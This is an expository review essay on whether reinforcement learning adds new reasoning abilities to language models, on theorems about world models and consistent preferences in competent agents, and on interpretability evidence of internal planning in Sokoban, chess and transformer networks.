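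Silver and colleagues argued that learning from a fixed body of data can be enough only for problems already largely solved in that data. For example, they wrote that records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its own attempts. In mathematics and programming, the model writes many solutions, a program checks the answers or runs tests on the code, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

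### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared base models, which had not had the reinforcement learning, with trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is

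pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 95 per cent and lowers the rate on B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 47.5 per cent. Given 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

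Yue and colleagues consistently found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

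Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this. Yue and colleagues took the 25 hardest questions that the base model solved in one set of school mathematics problems and read the solutions that reached the right answer. For 24 of the questions, at least one of these solutions had valid reasoning. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

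The training method itself helps explain the result. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each with a reward r of 1 or 0, and the update gives each attempt a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to learning (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has about a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a success. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms faced the same difficulty when they could not learn.

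Cai and colleagues got round this by finding problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method extends what the models can solve, but part of the gain comes from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k.

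The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites this result alongside controlled experiments in which models learned to combine skills in ways their base models had not shown even after extensive sampling. But it warns that pass@k can't be used to distinguish a new strategy from one that the base model uses very rarely.

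Later measurements of released models mostly favour Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, and divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, or giving an answer before the limit on length
- reliability, or being right more often once finished
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

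Under tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. That is a small gain, especially since a problem counted as out of reach after only eight failures. But one of Yang's main problem sets left out problems that a base model never solved, which limits how much reach could be measured on it. A larger, unfiltered set of physics problems served as a check.

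Yang's sample included a later version of the ProRL model. On physics problems, at the model's own length limit, its whole gain came from finishing more of its answers. This weakens the case for longer training, but it doesn't settle the question for logic puzzles, where the original model had made some of its clearest advances.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small language model for mathematics. The trained version solved 29 school problems that the base model failed, but the base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. The paper still found a modest improvement in reasoning after sustained training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

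Whether training produces general competence also depends on the state of the model when reinforcement learning starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites controlled work in which reinforcement learning generalised to harder problems when its examples were slightly harder than those in pre-training.

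In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining several simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill separately but still failed to improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After modest training on examples of how to combine the skills, they sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. Reinforcement learning can build a new combination only if the model sometimes produces it by chance, because otherwise there is no success to strengthen. This accounts for much of the conflicting evidence.

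The dispute is also partly about what counts as an ability. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, it will succeed on about 36 per cent of attempts, though it could already perform every step. The base model could solve the task in principle, but too rarely to be useful. Evidence that reinforcement learning seldom adds new kinds of reasoning is therefore compatible with large gains in what models can do in practice.

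### How far general competence has come

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. Its tasks are small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at the test's release in March 2026. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent.

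The foundation measured that score with the standard harness it uses to compare models on equal terms. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, competence depends on the software around a model as well as on its weights.

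A rise this fast makes it hard to argue that current methods can't produce systems that learn unfamiliar rules. But a high score doesn't establish competence at months-long projects, physical work or tasks where success is hard to judge. The test also doesn't measure whether a system retains what it learned in one game and uses it much later. Keeping the test games private prevents simple memorisation, but developers can still train models on similar games, so part of a rise may come from that practice.

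### Which pressures have worked

Training on broad data has the best record of producing general competence. It accounts for most of the range of tasks that language models can do. DeepMind's discovered learning rule and the agents trained in XLand also improved with more varied training. AlphaZero, by contrast, trained on one game per run, and each run produced superhuman skill at that game alone.

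Training with verifiable rewards has worked best at making competence reliable. It also lets a program improve beyond human examples, as AlphaZero did. But it needs an accurate automatic check, which is available for mathematics, programming and games but not for running a company.

Curricula and self-play keep that reward informative. When a reward is either 0 or 1 and the chance of success is p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds and greatest at p = 0.5. In a game without draws, an agent that plays against a copy of itself wins half the time, however strong it becomes. Outside games, designers have to find tasks of suitable difficulty, as in XLand and the experiment by Cai and colleagues.

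The most competent current systems combine these pressures, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Because these systems also all began with human data, Silver and colleagues' proposal that one reward in one rich environment would be enough remains untested at the level of general competence.

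## Must a generally competent system have a world model or a consistent set of preferences?

An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must act in a way that reveals how its environment works, and in that sense has a world model. Nobody has proved anything comparable about consistent preferences. Arguments on both questions often take the form of selection theorems.

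### Selection theorems

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses the term "selection theorems" for results about what kind of agent a given selection process will favour. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to his proposal, applies the idea to any process that keeps some agents and removes others, such as natural selection, a market bankrupting bad traders or an engineer scrapping prototypes.

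One such result comes from gambling. Suppose traders can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on events that have a 60 per cent chance of happening. A trader who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly go bankrupt soon. The Kelly criterion, a rule from the 1950s, gives a stake of 20 per cent of the trader's current wealth. In the long run, a trader who follows it will almost certainly overtake anyone who always stakes a different share. Selection by wealth should therefore favour traders who stake 20 per cent.

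This conclusion also assumes that selection can reach the better strategy. If no trader ever stakes 20 per cent, the market cannot select for that stake. Many selection theorems prove only that agents without a certain structure do worse than some agent that has it. Evolution or gradient descent may still never find that agent, just as they may never find a search procedure that is useless until all its parts are in place.

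### A theorem about world models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. It shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller of a system always responds to a given state with the same action, and that action could be the same for every state. This is much weaker than the theorem's supposed conclusion, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

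Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in. Each action a in state s has a fixed probability P of leading to state s′. The agent's policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action given the same goal and history.

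A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

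Under these assumptions, anyone who knows which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability. For any n above 1, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001, the maximum error is about 0.07.

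The agent's world model may be much less accurate for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error at a depth of 101 is nearly five times P.

### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 30 per cent of the time. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses the red button, it succeeds only if the gate opens at most r times, and if it presses the green button, only if the gate opens more than r times.

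The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, so when r is 2 the best choice is green. The chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so when r is 3 the best choice is red. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch to red at r = 3 can work out that the gate opens between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time, without watching the lever. More pulls would narrow this range.

An imperfect agent with failure rate δ may choose the worse button if that button's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent would still have to switch at r = 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer would learn less.

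These goals need planning over many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if nothing about the size of a transition probability can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, so it would make the same choice whether two actions had chances of success of 90 and 10 per cent or 51 and 49 per cent.

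To test the theorem, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in this environment, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Even so, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, although the environment was tiny.

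### How much competence does the theorem require?

A constant failure rate is a demanding assumption, because small errors accumulate over a long goal. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent of the best possible chance of achieving each sub-goal. Over 101 sub-goals, it has 36 per cent of the best possible chance overall, and the maximum error for P = 0.5 is about 0.12. Over 1,001 sub-goals, it has about 0.004 per cent, and the formula gives a maximum error greater than 1, which places no restriction on the error.

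*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. Competence in the real world is also uneven. An agent may know exactly how to get past a login page but very little about the rest of the website.

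Lu and colleagues therefore judge an agent only on goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition. If its failure rate on these goals is δ, below 0.5, then the error for that transition is at most

1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

For short goals, this gives a much better guarantee than the original theorem. But the second term does not depend on n, so longer goals cannot reduce the maximum error to zero unless the agent is perfect. The procedure that certifies a transition needs the true value of P as an input, so it checks whether an agent encodes a value that the examiner already knows.

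### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance while revealing nothing. For n trials, which make up a goal of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

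√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ 3n + 1 ÷ n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ))

The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. The table compares the maximum errors for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Maximum goal depth | Deterministic agent (Richens and colleagues) | Agent that may choose at random (Cifuentes) | Deterministic agent, goals about one transition (Lu and colleagues) |
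|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original proof has to list every order in which the gate could open, and there are 184,756 ways for it to open exactly ten times in 20 pulls. Each of Cifuentes's goals offers only two sequences, such as "the gate opens on the next pull" and "the gate stays shut for the next s pulls". If the gate opens 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34 per cent likely) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24 per cent). These two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

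His most surprising claim is that the theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent only needs to know which button to press. After that first action, it can move at random and will eventually pull the lever often enough.

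Cifuentes notes that a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world if its goals referred only to what it could observe, and that his result might also be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long. His extension to random policies is therefore more informative about real agents than his extension to hidden states.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) argues more cautiously that, to perform well when some states are hidden, an agent must remember whatever it needs to predict the outcomes its goals depend on. It need not identify the true hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations.

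Nayebi's proof uses bets and needs only good average performance. Suppose the better of two bets wins with probability ½ + m, the other wins the rest of the time, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. The agent then falls short of the best possible chance of success by a fraction

δ = 4mw ÷ (1 + 2m)

If the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time, an agent with a shortfall of 0.1 picks the wrong one 15 per cent of the time. If the better bet wins only 55 per cent of the time, an agent with the same shortfall can pick the wrong one 55 per cent of the time. We can therefore infer what the agent knows only from bets that it is actually offered and that have a clear favourite.

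Memory matters for a similar reason when an agent isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two mazes have an identical junction, but the food is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that an agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the difference is at least

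1 − 2ε ÷ (ρg)

where 0 means identical memories and 1 means no overlap. Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible value, ρ is the minimum probability that a good agent reaches the junction, and g is how much better the right turn is than the wrong one. If ε is 0.05 and both ρ and g are 1, the difference is at least 0.9.

This doesn't require the agent to know anything else about the mazes. Yamin and colleagues also prove that the agent's memory contains a model of what each action does, but only by assuming that the memory is enough to answer a range of other questions about the next step.

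### Having a model and using one

The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an agent's policy determines a world model, but not that the agent uses one. An agent with a purely amortised policy could pass every test in the theorem by looking up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. An observer could calculate the transition probabilities from this table, even though the agent never predicts anything.

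Richens and colleagues accept this limit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be regarded as containing one implicitly. The theorem uses the term in this weak sense.

A real network couldn't store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth. The compression argument for search therefore applies to world models too, but the theorem doesn't include it. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it plans.

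The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has goals of its own. Someone else supplies each goal, and the same policy would pursue the opposite goal if given that instead. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do without a goal.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could replace theories that food supply or social life drove the evolution of human-level abilities, since even simple navigation goals require a world model. That suggestion is too strong, because the theorem establishes only what an animal would need to achieve long goals reliably. Biologists still have to explain why some animals came under pressure to do so and most did not, which is the purpose of the ecological and social hypotheses.

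### The argument for consistent preferences

Coherence arguments start from the idea that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. In what philosophers call a money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can get it to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent ends up with what it had at the start and £3 less.

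*Understanding Selection Theorems* describes a cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor when the floor is unpolished and an unpolished floor when it is polished. The robot never leaves the first room, so its designer would choose a different prototype.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

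- completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a preference
- independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which it prefers

Such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, and chose the option with the highest total

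Σ p(o)u(o)

where p(o) is the probability of the outcome under that option. The coherence argument adds that agents that break these conditions waste resources, so selection should remove them and leave agents that maximise expected utility.

That step needs assumptions well beyond the theorem. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, the argument assumes that agents compete for a measurable, interchangeable resource and that every action is a bet that may gain or lose some of it. Markets come close to this. Natural selection fits less well, because animals can't spend reproductive fitness, which is a label that biologists find useful.

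The losses also have to occur. An animal with circular preferences loses nothing if it never meets a sequence of choices that exploits them.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Critics also object that maximising expected utility can be an empty description. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that it can trivially describe any behaviour if utility depends on whole histories of actions. As with the bottle cap, we can assign the cleaning robot a utility of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else.

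The statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that lets us infer an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities from its preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem avoids this problem because it requires the agent to succeed in the actual environment.

Defenders can reply by restricting what utility may depend on. If the designer cares only about clean floors, or the trader only about money, then the robot's behaviour and the circular trades are wasteful. This reply works, but the conclusion then depends largely on the restriction, because consistency alone doesn't imply that an agent wants money or that it cares about outcomes more than about its own actions.

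### Agents with incomplete preferences

Completeness is the most disputed of the four conditions. Someone may have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris offer rises by £100. Her preferences are incomplete, because if she were exactly indifferent between the original offers, the extra £100 would make her prefer Paris.

An agent can choose an option without preferring it, for instance by picking at random, so making choices doesn't require complete preferences. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) claims instead that agents could not choose actions without complete and transitive preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people often defend completeness on similar grounds, arguing that everyone makes choices in the end. It also reports that several leading decision theorists, including Savage, have argued that rationality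 does not require completeness.

Incomplete preferences can still be orderly. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes theories that represent them with a set of expected utilities. In a simple version, the agent prefers one option to another only if every utility function in the set ranks it higher. An animal that has to balance food against safety might work like this.

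A stronger defence of completeness is another money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published in 2022. Suppose the woman has been offered the better-paid Paris job. She has no preference against swapping it for the Rome job, and then none against swapping the Rome job for the original Paris job. The two swaps would leave her £100 worse off.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) answers with a rule for sequences of choices that the philosopher Petersen proposed in 2023. The rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Roughly, the woman refuses any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She may swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, but she will not then accept the Paris job at the original, lower pay. To follow the rule, she only has to remember what she has turned down.

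This also weakens the case for the other conditions, because their money pumps assume completeness too, as *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C violates transitivity, yet the same rule stops a trader from leading it back to A with less money. *Absolutist AI* also cites a 2023 critique by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning agents will learn to maximise expected value.

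Keeping preferences consistent also takes resources. An agent that chooses between outcomes with 20 yes-or-no features faces about a million outcomes and more than 500 billion pairs to keep consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving like an expected utility maximiser may take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. If so, selection would correct only the inconsistencies that do serious harm.

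Defenders of coherence arguments still have a good reply, which is that an agent can avoid money pumps and still be selected against. Suppose training gives 10 points for one action and 12 for another, and an agent with no preference between them picks at random. No trader can exploit it, but it averages 11 points, so training will favour an agent that always takes the 12-point action. A single score ranks every pair of results, and selection on that score will tend to remove any gap in the agent's preferences that lowers its score.

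However, like all selection, this pressure does not determine choices that never come up in training or don't affect the score. It also favours whatever the score rewards, which may not be outcomes. *Absolutist AI* considers systems trained to respect absolute constraints, however good the result of breaking them might be. If training penalises the forbidden act itself, a system does not lower its score by refusing a violation that would have good results, so selection does not push it to behave like an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

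## Do trained neural networks search internally?

Some trained networks form plans internally, and at least one, a small network that plays a puzzle game, also chooses between competing plans. The evidence is weaker for large language models, except when they write out their reasoning. Researchers have to examine what happens inside a network to tell whether it plans, because an agent that looked up its actions in a big enough table would behave just like one that planned.

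### What counts as evidence

When a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for a plan by training a probe, a very simple model that predicts something from the activations, such as where the agent will be ten moves later. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations to encode a different plan and check whether the behaviour changes to match. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies both tests to language models and counts a plan as causally active only if swapping the activations redirects the output.

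A third sign is that the plan improves when the network has more time to compute, whereas extra time would not improve a stored response.

A network could pass all three tests without being an optimiser in the narrow sense, which requires searching through options and scoring them against a stored criterion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and picking the one with the highest value.

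### A network that plays Sokoban

The strongest case comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on 900,000 levels of the puzzle game Sokoban, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move. It solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent. They tested for planning only through the network's behaviour and did not look for a plan inside it.

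Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received as input only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

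They then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited the activations to represent the short route as one the agent would never take, and the start of the long route as its next direction. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits made it push a box along a longer route in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random edits of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent of attempts.

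The plans also improved with extra time. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time around when these plans appeared.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so the walking gives the network extra computation when it is most useful.

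All this is good evidence that the network has a plan, but it doesn't show that the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues found levels in which the network began with a blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. That looks like the network evaluating its plans, but these were selected examples. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to find the value of each plan with a trained probe and failed. The benefit of extra time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, would have examined. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

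### Does the Sokoban network compare plans?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. In *Interpreting learned search*, they describe the network's memory as 96 grids, or channels, each with one number for every square of the board. They identify 59 of these as path channels. For example, a high number in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by only 10.5 per cent.

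The network builds a plan by growing it:

- It starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets.
- Certain weights extend each piece a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet or reach an obstacle.
- Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along the piece that hit the wall and weaken it, so that another branch can grow.
- If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

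The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. In one level, they changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across many levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85 per cent of cases for moves far in the future and 49 per cent for moves in the next few steps. When they cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

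This is much closer to a search. The extension weights act as a simple world model, because they mark the square where a box would end up if pushed. The network also develops competing routes and keeps one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. No mesa-optimiser of this kind was known in 2019.

But the network keeps the path with the strongest activations, and that strength doesn't measure the path's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, the researchers set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each already in its plan. It chose the longer route, because the final stretch of that route produced stronger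 activations. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter.

So the network compares options, partly by which path is completed first. Its preference for short routes exists only in the way paths grow, and researchers have not found a separate part of the network that scores a finished plan by what it would achieve. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to have an explicitly represented objective, and by that definition one could reasonably say that the network only partly qualifies.

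Four other training runs produced the same kinds of channel. In the main run, the competition between directions appeared within the first 1 per cent of training. Gradient descent therefore found this procedure without much difficulty, even though parts of a search can be useless on their own. The network's design probably helped, because its channels have the same layout as the board. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without this layout solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels, and that a simpler one did not improve with extra time.

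The account is also incomplete. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason, and 21 of the channels have no clear meaning. On boards much larger than those in training, paths fade after 10 to 15 squares.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a search written by programmers with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network processes a position once and picks a move, yet its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600. Its training target was how often the full engine's search visited each move, so gradient descent selected for a network that could predict the results of a search.

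Jenner's team collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, in which the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move ends should affect its choice of first move.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied the network's activations for the altered position into its processing of the original, one square at a time. On average, copying the activations for the square where the third move ends reduced the odds of the right answer by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The other squares each had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds, except for the altered square and the square where the first move ends.

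They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching off that one link would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A simple probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

These experiments followed only the best line, so they don't show that the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. A search requires the network to consider at least two lines, but it must also score them and act on the scores.

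Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but dropped in later layers, so the network played a different move. The researchers studied 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead as in the puzzles it solved. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice or another forcing sequence, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

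The network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move the network chose. An optimiser that used this estimate as its criterion would not have made that choice. The network alone is therefore better described as a mixture of look-ahead and stored heuristics. The full engine, which includes a programmed search, easily meets the narrow definition.

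### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A different proposal is that transformers learn in context by running gradient descent on the examples in their input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, shows that a single simplified attention layer can perform one step of it.

Suppose the input contains example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new x, and the task is to predict the new y with a linear model Wx. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error makes the prediction

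ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size. An attention layer combines information from earlier positions in the input. In the simplified "linear" kind, the output is

Σvalueᵢ(keyᵢ · query)

and the layer computes the values, keys and query from its inputs. If the values are ηyᵢ, the keys are xᵢ and the query is x, the two formulas are the same.

For example, the pairs might be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a step size of 0.1 and a new x of 3, for which the right answer is 6. One step raises W from 0 to 1, which gives a prediction of 3. A second layer can repeat the step, which raises W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

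Von Oswald and colleagues report that small transformers trained on such problems learn this construction. They expected it to explain only a limited part of how ordinary transformers learn from their input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they extended the hypothesis to models that predict the next item in a sequence. On this view, training produces a procedure that builds a small model of the current sequence and improves it by gradient descent as more of the sequence arrives.

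The step from these models to real language models is large. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks in this way, but very little research on tasks that resemble real language. It also calls for better ways to distinguish this kind of learning from others. Matching predictions are weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answer. The networks that learned ridge regression, for instance, might have computed it by a formula. A language model's answer can also change when the examples are reordered, which would not happen if the model were taking a gradient step on the whole set.

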